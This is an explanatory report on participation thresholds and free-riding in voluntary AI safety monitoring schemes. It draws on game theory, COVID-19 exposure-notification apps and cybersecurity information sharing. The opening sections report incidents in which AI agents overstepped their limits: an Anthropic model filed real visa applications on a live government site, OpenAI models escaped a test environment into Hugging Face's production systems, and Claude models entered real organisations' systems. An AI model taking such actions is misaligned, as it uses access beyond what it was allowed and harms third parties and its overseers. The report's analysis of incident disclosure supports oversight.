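# Participation thresholds and free-riding in voluntary AI safety monitoring schemes

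## How participation thresholds and free-riding work

In voluntary AI safety monitoring schemes, AI developers and their suppliers share information about risk without a legal duty to do so. These schemes include incident databases, registers of large training runs, joint safety tests and exchanges of threat information. Most produce little of value until enough of the right organisations take part. But each organisation bears the full burden of its own participation and gets only a share of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists and political scientists have studied this collective action problem since the 1960s.

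An incident disclosed in October 2026 illustrates most of the free-riding problem. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that one of its models had submitted real government forms during a test that called for filling in a practice copy. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised, which makes this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself and took the press coverage that followed. Any rival that tests agents on mock web forms could read the account and check its own set-up for the same fault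 without any embarrassment.

The legal consequences are easier to see in a more serious case, an actual breach. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Within two weeks, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A public interest law group sued in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued in November, seeking an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

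Not all of this resulted from the disclosure. Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did, so the news would probably have come out anyway, and the suits are about the breach. Still, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and the state put that number in its complaint. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also faults the company for telling it too little, so withholding information had consequences too.

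OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into real organisations' systems. The company urged other labs to run similar reviews. By publishing what it found, Anthropic took on part of the burden of disclosure too. A lab that ran the same search and kept quiet would have benefited from OpenAI's disclosure without sharing that burden.

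### Public goods, club goods and coverage

OpenAI's published account of the breach is a public good, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Free-riding is enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it. A club good is a shared benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange cyber-threat information, provides a club good when it sends warnings only to members. Excluding outsiders gives firms a reason to join that a public database cannot.

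However, few safety benefits are limited entirely to the club's members. If members use a private warning to prevent an accident, outsiders are also safer and avoid damage to their reputations. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, told Basu in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. In that sense, a sector's reputation is a public good that careless firms benefit from while careful firms maintain it.

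A participation threshold is the level of participation below which a scheme gives little or none of its intended benefit. Participation can be measured by membership, coverage or contribution. Membership is the number of participants, which is the easiest measure to count and often the least informative. Coverage is the participants' share of the relevant activity (models, compute or incidents). Suppose one large developer uses 70% of the world's training compute and nine small ones use the rest. A register that only the nine small firms join includes 90% of developers but covers 30% of compute. Contribution is what a participant actually reports or shares. A firm that joins but never files a report raises membership, and coverage on paper, without adding any information.

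### Four ways in which participation becomes benefit

In an additive scheme, each report helps on its own, so there is no sharp participation threshold. An engineer looking for failures to avoid can use one good report in an incident database even if nobody else files anything. But the engineer will usually learn less from the tenth account of an agent escaping through the same misconfigured server than from the first. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* analyses this case, in which each extra participant adds something but less than the one before, and treats it as a form of the many-person prisoner's dilemma.

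A pairwise scheme produces a benefit only where both sides of an encounter take part. Exposure-notification apps warned phone users that they had been near someone with COVID-19. Both phones had to be running the app, so the share of encounters covered was well below the share of people who used it. Similarly, two AI developers need both sets of records to catch a user who splits a harmful project between their models so that neither half looks alarming.

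In a step scheme, nothing happens until participation reaches a minimum. For example, a body might collect confidential incident counts from firms and publish an industry average. With only two contributors, each could use the average and its own count to work out its rival's, so the body publishes nothing until, say, four firms have contributed.

In a weakest-link scheme, one absentee can make the whole scheme fail. A register of large training runs, for example, is meant to assure governments that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, and it cannot do so if even one big data centre is left out. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies rules by which players respond to one another. It finds that sensible rules follow the lowest action among the other players in weakest-link games, but the average action in ordinary public-good games. High average participation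 in a compute register is therefore weak evidence that the register works.

A scheme can fall under more than one of these types, depending on its use. Incident reports are additive when they are used to learn lessons, but behave more like a step when they are used to estimate accident rates, because a rate computed from a few volunteers may mislead more than it informs.

### Six firms and a minimum of four

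*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) provides a standard model of the step case. Each member of a group decides whether to make a fixed contribution, and if enough do, everyone benefits, including those who did not contribute. Suppose six identical firms are deciding whether to join the statistics body just described. Each firm gains 5 if at least four join. Joining costs 1.5, which is not refunded if the scheme fails. A firm's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other five join.

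| Other firms that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 or 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.5 | 5 |

A firm does better by joining than by staying out only in the middle row, where its decision brings the group up to the threshold. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Nobody joining is an equilibrium, because a firm that joined alone would go from 0 to −1.5. Exactly four firms joining is also an equilibrium, because any of the four would drop from 3.5 to 0 by leaving the other three, and either of the two outsiders would drop from 5 to 3.5 by joining.

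No other fixed number is stable. With three members, those three are paying for nothing and would like to leave, while each outsider would like to come in as the fourth. With five or six, any member can leave and still collect the 5. Four members is also the best outcome for the group as a whole, with a total of 24 against 21 if all six join and 0 if none do. (In a pure step scheme the fifth and sixth members add cost and no benefit, which is seldom quite true of real monitoring.)

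Firms outside the group do better than members, with a payoff of 5 compared with 3.5, and nothing in the model determines which firms end up inside. Six firms can form 15 different groups of four, and each firm prefers a group that leaves it out.

Suppose then that the firms have no agreed list of members and each joins with the same probability *p*. A firm leaves such a decision to chance only if joining and staying out pay equally well on average. Joining makes a difference only when exactly three of the other five join, so the probability of that event, multiplied by the benefit of 5, has to equal the cost of 1.5:

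10 *p*³ (1 − *p*)² = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three firms out of five. The equation has two solutions, *p* ≈ 0.48 and *p* ≈ 0.71. At 0.48 the group reaches four members about 31% of the time, and at 0.71 about 76% of the time. These are the game's symmetric mixed equilibria, "symmetric" because all firms behave alike and "mixed" because they randomise. The average payoff per firm is about 0.8 in the low equilibrium and 2.8 in the high one. Both are worse than an agreed list of four, under which even the firms that pay net 3.5.

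Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, point out that the two solutions differ in stability. If firms expect one another to join with a probability slightly below 0.48, joining is not worthwhile, so fewer join and participation falls to zero. If they expect a probability slightly above 0.48, joining is worthwhile and participation rises to 0.71, where the temptation to leave the job to others stops it from rising further. The lower solution is thus best read as a tipping point between two stable outcomes, one with participation at 0.71 and one in which no firm joins.

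Small changes in the cost of joining can matter a great deal. The left side of the equation peaks at about 0.346, when *p* = 0.6, so the equation has no solution once joining costs more than about 1.73. If an extra round of legal review raised the cost from 1.5 to 1.75, the only equilibrium in which all firms behave alike would be the one where nobody joins. An agreed group of four would easily survive the same increase, with each member still netting 3.25. This is a fairly strong argument for agreeing on which firms will take part, by name, rather than just inviting any firm to join.

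In this deliberately simple model, firms are identical, know all the costs and choose only once. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) differ in size, are uncertain about their legal exposure, and deal with each other year after year, so they can reward and punish past behaviour. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Fear and free-riding

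The table shows two reasons for a firm to stay out. In the top row, too few others will join, so the firm's contribution would be wasted, while in the bottom row enough others will join without it. An observer who sees only that the firm stayed out can't tell which reason applies.

If each of the other five firms joins with probability 0.3, the chance that fewer than three of them join is about 84%, so a sixth firm that joined would most likely lose its 1.5 for nothing. If each joins with probability 0.9, the chance that at least four of them join is about 92%, so the sixth firm would most likely receive its 5 without joining. The sixth firm stays out in both cases, but it is free-riding only in the second. In the first, it stays out because it fears that too few others will join.

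Researchers themselves can blur the difference between free-riding and holding back because the threshold seems out of reach. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) reports an experiment using a two-player game. The pair had to recycle 84 items between them to earn a group benefit, and neither player could reach 84 alone. The paper notes that if one player expects the other to do nothing, any effort is wasted. Yet it describes the outcome where both do nothing as full free-riding, even though neither player is benefiting from the other's effort.

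The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one motive may not affect the other. Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied a version of their game in which contributors get a refund if the group misses its minimum. A refund removes the fear of contributing in vain but not the incentive to free-ride. They show that for every mixed equilibrium without a refund, there is a corresponding one with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher. In the six-firm example, a refund removes the tipping point at 0.48, each firm joins with a probability of about 0.75, and the group reaches four about 82% of the time. It still falls short about 18% of the time, which refunds cannot fix. A company cannot take back an incident report that its rivals have already read, so in monitoring the equivalent of a refund would be something like a report that stays sealed until enough others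 arrive, or a conditional commitment, which binds only if enough others make or keep it.

Which motive dominates depends largely on the type of scheme. In an additive scheme, a firm's report is worth about the same whatever the others do, so fear hardly matters. If the firm would lose more by reporting than it would gain, it stays out and benefits from the others' reports. In a weakest-link scheme, fear dominates. If all six firms had to join before anyone gained, no firm could free-ride, because its absence would destroy the benefit. Nöldeke and Peña set this case aside as an "assurance problem", in which full participation is an equilibrium and the players need only trust one another to join. That holds if every firm wants the assurance, but a firm that means to train a model in secret gains by staying out, even if it trusts the others to join. Firms in step schemes have both motives.

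### Group size and tipping

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the usual starting point on the effect of group size, Mancur Olson argued that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Economists found this hard to prove for every kind of collective action, but Nöldeke and Peña prove it for the step game when the minimum stays fixed and the group plays its best symmetric equilibrium. As the group grows, each member's payoff and the chance of success both fall, because every extra potential contributor makes it less likely that any one firm's decision will determine whether the minimum is met.

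With a minimum of four and a cost of 1.5, five firms succeed about 91% of the time, six about 76% and seven about 63%. With eight, the equation has no solution and nobody joins. This should be mildly encouraging for schemes among the few frontier developers, and discouraging for schemes that depend on the thousands of companies that deploy their models. Olson also saw that a member with a large enough stake may supply the good alone, which is one reason to identify the biggest participant before counting the others.

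In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described people who decide one after another whether to join. Each person has their own threshold, which is the number of others who must join before they will. If six firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first joins unprompted, the second follows, and so on until all six have joined. If the second firm's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would join, because each of the others would be waiting for at least two firms. Participation would fall from six firms to one, even though only one firm had become less willing. Low turnout is therefore poor evidence of low willingness, and winning over one early member can raise participation more than persuading several late ones.

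### Other reasons for staying out

Many firms report nothing for reasons other than fear of acting alone or hope of free-riding. The most common of these is probably liability. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, asks why companies still do not regularly supply incident data after eight years, although they know most about why their systems fail. He answers that an incident record documents harm, which a plaintiff has to establish, and that a court may order the company to hand the record over. He cites the March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand further lawsuits awaiting the result. Many companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes but are not labelled as records of harm.

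In terms of the six-firm game, liability raises the cost of joining, and a safe harbour lowers it again by giving those who report legal protection, such as limited penalties or confidentiality. McGregor's advice to companies is more modest. He recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal exposure. That would make the company's own products safer but do little for the safety of other companies' products.

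According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Agreed rules on redaction might ease that concern, as might an intermediary that receives the details and passes on only the lesson, but immunity from lawsuits would not. Outsiders can't easily tell a real trade secret from a false claim of one, so a firm that wants to free-ride has an incentive to claim secrecy.

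Antitrust law is another concern, because it restricts what competitors may tell each other, and a lawyer may advise against any standing exchange between rival labs. To address this, a firm needs a clear legal exemption or advance clearance from the regulator. The US Congress included such an exemption for cyber-threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

Finally, a firm may not have noticed the incident. OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic missed an incident even though it was looking for them. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, left out a batch that had also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, staff came across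 the batch and found in it a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found nothing else as serious. Better logs, searches on this scale and outside detection might produce reports of such incidents, but a safe harbour or an assurance that other firms will report too will not, because the firm hasn't decided to stay silent. A penalty for failing to report could even make things worse if it applied only to known incidents, since firms that searched less would have fewer incidents to declare.

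These differences underlie a current dispute over whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends a legal duty to report near misses as well as actual harm, with a penalty for failing to report. It also recommends trial safe harbours for early and candid reports, and rules on what data developers must preserve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, argues in a 2026 issue brief that voluntary channels are generally better suited to lower-risk and precursor events, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage firms from sharing early warnings. The Forum's objection is reasonable if firms withhold near misses mainly for fear of lawsuits, at least when the mandate offers no legal protection. But if they withhold them because a rival's report is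 as useful to them as their own, voluntary channels will continue to receive few reports.

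## Exposure-notification apps: what uptake achieved

COVID-19 exposure apps are probably the best-measured example of a pairwise scheme. Governments released dozens, most of them voluntary, so researchers could compare the share of people who joined with the number of infections prevented, though they did so less often than one might hope. Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist, proposed the British app and later helped to evaluate it. In *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (2025), he told the UK's Covid inquiry that designers often put privacy first, and that as a side effect most countries never found out whether their apps worked.

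Each phone running the app sends out an anonymous code over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby, using signal strength as a rough guide to distance. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the system alerts the phones that were close enough for long enough, which for the British app meant roughly 2 metres for 15 minutes. A phone without the app neither sends nor stores codes, so the system records a contact only if both people run it.

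Exposure-notification apps were attractive because they could alert contacts quickly. Fraser's group estimated that about half of all transmissions came from people who had no symptoms at the time, so tracers had to reach contacts fast. Manual tracing took about 12 hours of work for each positive case, according to *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Singapore. The British app usually sent its alerts within four hours.

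### Uptake squared

If a share *p* of the population uses the app and people mix at random, the chance that both people in a contact are users is *p*². Coverage, here the share of contacts that the app can record, is therefore also *p*², so doubling uptake quadruples it. Coverage is about 2% at 15% uptake, 8% at 28% and 36% at 60%.

How much a new user benefits also depends on how many others have joined. The app can record 15% of that person's contacts at 15% uptake and 60% at 60% uptake. Early users therefore have some reason to fear wasting their effort, but joining does not suddenly become pointless below a particular level of uptake.

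People do not mix at random, and clustering among app users can raise coverage considerably. Suppose that 28% of a city uses the app, but uptake is 50% in one half of the city and 6% in the other, and people meet only others from their own half. Coverage is then 25% in the first half and 0.4% in the second, or about 13% overall, compared with 8% under random mixing. (When groups do not mix, coverage is the square of average uptake plus the variance of uptake between groups.) If app users met only each other, coverage would reach its maximum of 28%.

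Over the British app's first year, average uptake was 15.8% in the tenth of local areas with the fewest users and 35.3% in the tenth with the most. Squaring those figures gives coverage of about 2.5% and 12.5%, a fivefold gap.

Organisers can also aim for clustering. WeHealth's *How many people need to use exposure notification for it to work?* describes how the University of Arizona concentrated on getting students on campus to install the company's app. The worry there was that cautious students would install it and those going to parties would not, which would leave the riskiest contacts uncovered even if average uptake was high.

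Coverage is only an upper limit on what the app can do, because some contacts are lost at every later step. With 28% uptake and random mixing, coverage is 8%. If 80% of users keep Bluetooth tracing switched on, it falls to 5%, and if the phones detect 80% of the contacts they should, it falls to 4%. If half of the users who test positive agree to alert their contacts, 2% of contacts receive an alert. If half of those people stay at home, the app has isolated about 1% of the relevant contacts.

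Only the last of the rates above is a guess. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 71% and 88% of active users had tracing switched on, and that 40% to 55% of users who recorded a positive test consented to contact tracing. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) reports a measured technical detection rate of 80% in Norway.

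Even a 1% reduction in transmission adds up, because epidemics compound. With about six days between one infection and the next, there were about 16 rounds of transmission in the last 14 weeks of 2020. If the app cut transmission by 1% in each round, the last round would be about 15% smaller than without the app. This illustration is rough and ignores infections that a contact passes on before the alert arrives, but it helps explain why apps with low coverage could prevent a noticeable number of cases.

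### Where the 60% figure came from

*Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020) was a report for NHSX, the British health service's digital unit, dated 16 April 2020. It simulated a city of one million people and found that an app could suppress the epidemic if 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the whole population, used it. The University of Oxford (2020) announced this as "approximately 60%" and added that lower use would still help. Many journalists and officials that year took this figure to be the minimum for an app to be of any use.

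The result depended on some demanding assumptions. The simulated city had already been through a 35-day lockdown, and people over 70 continued to shield afterwards. Four in five people with symptoms stayed at home with their households, whether or not they had the app. Everyone who received an alert began isolating, and 2% gave up each day. Users set off alerts by reporting symptoms, without waiting for a test. When the group assumed fast epidemic growth, suppression also required contacts' households to quarantine. One pessimistic assumption was that everybody else went back to socialising as they had before the pandemic.

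The 56% figure was for an app used alongside other measures, in a stricter system than the one Britain launched in September 2020, which sent alerts only after a positive test.

The number reflects a real threshold. An epidemic grows if each case infects more than one other person on average and shrinks if each infects fewer than one. Hinch and colleagues estimated how much uptake would bring that average below one, given the other conditions in the simulation. More social distancing would reduce the uptake needed. Below the threshold, the app still prevents infections but doesn't stop the epidemic.

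In the same report's simulations, deaths after 140 days fell roughly in a straight line as uptake rose. The number of contacts detected rises with the square of uptake, but the size of an epidemic also responds non-linearly to transmission, and the two effects more or less cancelled out. Fraser told MIT Technology Review, in an interview excerpted in the blog post *Links for 2020-06-06* (2020), that his team had assumed low uptake would achieve very little, because 10% of 10% is only 1%. In a later simulation for Washington State, quoted by Linux Foundation Public Health (2020), 15% uptake reduced infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%.

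Some coverage treated the study's uptake figure for suppressing the virus as the minimum for an app to be useful. PoliticsHome's *The NHS Covid-19 App Has Only Had Half The Downloads* reported that 40% of adults with eligible phones had downloaded the British app, half of what researchers said was necessary for it to be effective in helping stop the virus. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* says the study never claimed a 60% threshold. This is correct if the threshold means a minimum for usefulness, but the study did give a figure for suppression.

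The misreading may itself have discouraged some people from installing the app. Someone who believes an app is worthless below 60% uptake, in a country where 20% have it, has a good reason not to install it. That person isn't free-riding, and reminding them of their duty to others wouldn't address their doubt that the app works. It is hard to know how many people the 60% figure put off.

### What the NHS app prevented

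*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers England and Wales from the app's launch on 24 September to the end of 2020. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* puts the number of regular users in this period at 16.5 million, about 28% of the population or 49% of people with a compatible phone. That may be slightly too high. Kendall and colleagues note that missing and duplicated data distorted the early counts, and that the number settled at around 13.5 million after an update in December fixed the problem. This was 23% of the population, or 29% of those over 16, who were old enough to use the app.

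Wymant and colleagues estimated the app's effect in two ways. They first used a model to estimate how many infections it prevented, based on the number of alerts, the chance that a person who received one was infected, and how that person's behaviour was likely to change. They also matched neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch, and checked whether the areas with more users went on to have fewer cases.

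| Estimate for September to December 2020 | Cases averted | Deaths averted | Fall in cases per extra percentage point of uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modelling | 284,000 (108,000 to 450,000) | 4,200 (1,600 to 6,600) | 0.8% (0.4% to 1.1%) |
| Matched areas | 594,000 (317,000 to 914,000) | 8,700 (4,700 to 13,500) | 2.3% (1.5% to 3.0%) |

*Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, reports about one case averted for each infected app user who agreed to have their contacts alerted.

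The lower estimate is probably safer. Areas where many people install a health app are also likely to have many people who wear masks and stay at home, and matching on earlier case numbers can't fully remove that difference. The modelling avoids this problem but depends on assumptions about how many people obeyed the alerts, which nobody could observe directly.

A change to the app's settings gives firmer evidence that the effect was real. An update on 29 October 2020 lowered the app's initially cautious threshold for sending alerts. Alerts per case rose by a factor of 2.9, and the app's estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Differences in character between users and non-users can't easily explain the jump, because users did not suddenly become more careful. The evaluators included people who had helped to design the app. Fraser responds that only a team close to the data system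 could have done the work rigorously, and that the group relied on peer review for outside scrutiny.

Kendall and colleagues extended the modelling to the whole first year and estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about how people behaved after an alert. Even the low estimate is hard to reconcile with Knowledge at Wharton's view that such apps are effective only in tight communities with high adoption, such as universities. Canada's app seems to have achieved much less. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that it averted up to 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most.

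### Seventeen contacts in New South Wales

Australia's COVIDSafe app had millions of registrations but contributed very little to contact tracing. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers the Western Pacific, describes a study of all adult cases from May to November 2020 in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state. In that study, the app found 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed, or 0.07% of the close contacts recorded.

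The review puts uptake at 44% of the general population, well above the British level, so low uptake does not explain this. But only 22% of people who caught the virus had used the app. If both figures are right, the app could cover at most about 10% of contacts between infected people and others (0.22 × 0.44), about half the 19% that squaring 44% would suggest. In Britain, by contrast, app users were well under half of the population, but for a long period they entered more than half of the country's positive tests into the app.

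COVIDSafe also detected contacts poorly. It picked up 15% of the close contacts it should have found, and only 39% of those it flagged were real close contacts, so tracers lost time sorting out the rest. It also had fewer contacts left to find. Manual tracers in England reached more contacts per case when case numbers were low, and the same was probably true in New South Wales, which had far fewer infections than Britain. An app adds most where manual tracers can't keep up. In Norway, where the data covered only 12.5% of adults, Elmokashfi and colleagues estimated that at least 11% of the contacts the app discovered could not have been found by manual tracing.

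### What changed uptake

Asking people in advance whether they would join was a poor guide to actual uptake. Fortune (2020) reported a British study that predicted up to 73% adoption for a well-designed app whose users got priority for tests, and at most 51% for the version then on trial on the Isle of Wight. About 38% of the island's people downloaded that version, and uptake of the national app that replaced it stayed well below both predictions.

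In a German experiment, Munzert and colleagues (2021) measured actual app use by combining an online survey panel with tracking data from participants' phones (*Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*). Small payments raised uptake strongly, while informational and motivational videos had very little effect. Uptake was lower among people with a higher risk of exposure, the same problem that weakened COVIDSafe. Other evidence also suggests that payments help, though much of it comes from hypothetical choices. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* cites two such studies, by Frimpong and Helleringer and by Jonker and colleagues, in which financial incentives made people more willing to download an app.

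These results suggest that many people who had not installed the app had no strong objection to it. The app seems to have been worth slightly less to them than the trouble of installing it, and a few euros made up the difference. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the benefit of an alert goes to the people the user then avoids infecting. But paying people to install the app does not ensure that they keep Bluetooth on or report a positive test.

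Something similar happened in Britain in spring 2021, when leaving contact details became compulsory at some venues and scanning a code with the app was the easy way to do it. Active users rose to 18 million by early July, but the number with tracing switched on peaked at 13.9 million, so roughly a quarter of users were contributing nothing to contact tracing. Both numbers then fell, possibly because so many people had been told to stay at home during that summer's surge of alerts, which newspapers called the "pingdemic". The burden of isolating after an alert was also a weakness from the start. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) criticised the lack of financial and practical support for people who had to isolate, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

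Singapore's TraceTogether app had weak adoption in the first months. The government then announced that people would need the app, or a small wearable token, to enter workplaces, shops and other venues, and most residents signed up. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, although officials had earlier said that they would use it only for contact tracing. The disclosure damaged public trust, and the following month parliament passed a law that limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. The venue rule took general effect in May 2021, later than planned. From then on, people who left the scheme would lose access to those venues, so high membership is weak evidence that the public had forgiven the government.

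High membership also doesn't show that the technology works. The Western Pacific review describes a ten-day test of TraceTogether on 18 hospital doctors in May 2020, in which the app detected none of the contacts that medical records showed. The test was tiny and early, but it suggests that a government could require people to carry an app that records very little.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

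A formula based on averages works for apps because no single phone matters among 13 million. There are only a few frontier developers, so it matters a great deal which of them join. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all usage, and some users split harmful projects between two of them in proportion to those shares. If two of the four developers compare records, they can see both halves of about 34% of the split projects if they are the two largest, but only about 6% if they are the two smallest.

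Even the 34% figure is too high for an AI monitoring scheme, because someone who wants to hide a harmful project can choose developers outside the scheme, whereas infections are not steered towards people without the app. Coverage of ordinary usage may therefore be a poor guide to coverage of deliberate misuse.

Developers also risk much more than app users did. An app user risked a week or two at home and perhaps some lost pay, and was identified only by an anonymous code. A developer that reports a serious incident may be giving evidence to a plaintiff, and there are so few developers that rivals could often guess the source of a report even with the name removed. The German payments worked because the obstacle was small. An incentive of that size would not persuade a company that expects a lawsuit, and a publicity campaign about the value of reporting would probably do no better than the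 videos did. An incentive for developers would have to reduce their legal exposure or outweigh it.

However, unlike millions of phone users, a few companies can each find out who else is joining before committing, and can refuse to join until a particular rival has signed.

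## Cybersecurity information sharing: many members, few contributors

Companies that defend computer networks have been able to choose their partners in this way since the late 1990s, when US industries began setting up private groups to exchange warnings about attacks. Congress later gave legal protection to firms that share such warnings, and the government built its own free exchange. The field therefore has long experience with schemes that are easy to join and don't require members to contribute.

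Much of what firms share is indicators of attack, such as the internet address behind a phishing campaign or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. They also share vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and incident accounts, which describe how intruders got in and what stopped them. Firms lose little by sharing an indicator because it describes the attacker more than the victim, but it goes out of date once the attacker changes address. An incident account stays useful for longer but is much more awkward to share because it may describe the firm's own mistakes.

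These schemes are mostly additive, so the main risk is free-riding, with firms collecting the warnings and sending none.

### ISACs and the rules of FS-ISAC

On 22 May 1998, presidential directive PDD-63 instructed US officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telephone networks, to create Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The directive left the design of the centres to the industries. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) mentions one that 19 leading technology companies announced in January 2001, and reports that participation varied between sectors.

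FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, dates from 1999. Its dues rise with the size of the institution. It vets applicants and admits only financial firms and closely related organisations, which makes its warnings a club good. Members can submit reports anonymously, so others can learn from an incident without knowing which firm it affected.

The sender also labels each item under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes that security teams in many sectors use. Red restricts an item to the people who received it. Amber lets recipients pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need it for their own protection, and green lets it circulate in the wider security community. Anyone may publish an item marked "clear".

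Members care about such rules because shared information does leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe the case of NGSS, a security company that had reported software flaws to CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. In January 2003 NGSS accused CERT of passing the details to outsiders, including potential competitors, and broke off relations.

These features make contributing safer but don't reward it. A bank that never files a report pays the same dues as a bank of the same size that files every week. Anonymity even helps free-riders a little, because it also hides which members never contribute.

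### Why a firm might withhold free information

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each want to avoid a breach. Each firm chooses its security spending *x* to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

*P*(*x*, *y*) × *L* + *x*

Here *L* is the loss from a breach and *P* is the probability of one, which falls as the firm's own spending or *y* rises. The variable *y* is the part of the partner's spending that benefits the firm through sharing. If the partner spends 8 and shares half of what it learns, *y* is 4.

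In the simplest version of the model, shared information is a perfect substitute for a firm's own security spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 if they were alone. If both share half their information, each can cut its spending to 6.7 and stay as secure as before, because it receives the equivalent of another 3.3 from the other firm.

Suppose one firm stops sharing while its partner continues. The partner receives nothing and must go back to spending 10. Half of that spending benefits the firm that stopped, which can cut its own spending to 5. The table shows what a firm spends in each of the four cases. The firm is equally secure in all of them, so spending less is better.

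| | Partner shares half | Partner shares nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm shares half** | 6.7 | 10 |
| **Firm shares nothing** | 5 | 10 |

Withholding is never worse for either firm and is sometimes better, so both withhold and each spends 10. Gordon and colleagues conclude that no sharing is the only equilibrium. In this example, though, one-sided sharing is also an equilibrium, because a firm whose partner shares nothing loses nothing by sharing. Even a small cost of sharing, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, would remove that exception.

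Sharing is free in this model, and the firms don't compete with each other. A firm withholds only because an uninformed partner has to spend more on security, which leaves the partner with more to share. That incentive depends on the partner continuing to share while getting nothing back, which is hard to believe of two firms that deal with each other every year but easier to believe of an ISAC with hundreds of members and anonymous reports.

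Sharing can also make a firm less secure. Firms respond to free help by spending less on security, so when information and spending are not perfect substitutes, the breach probability may rise or fall. In one of the paper's numerical examples, sharing leads a firm to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its breach probability rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because its savings exceed the cost of the extra risk.

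Gordon and colleagues show that a sharing body could remove the incentive to withhold information by charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer. Each member would also receive a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Withholding a useful warning would then cost a firm as much as it cost the victim. The body would need to know each member's possible losses and chance of a breach, so the scheme is more useful as a benchmark than as a plan. Gordon and colleagues also mention variable fees, subsidised insurance and regulation.

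There was little evidence on actual sharing at the time, but it fit the theory. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

### When sharing and spending reinforce each other

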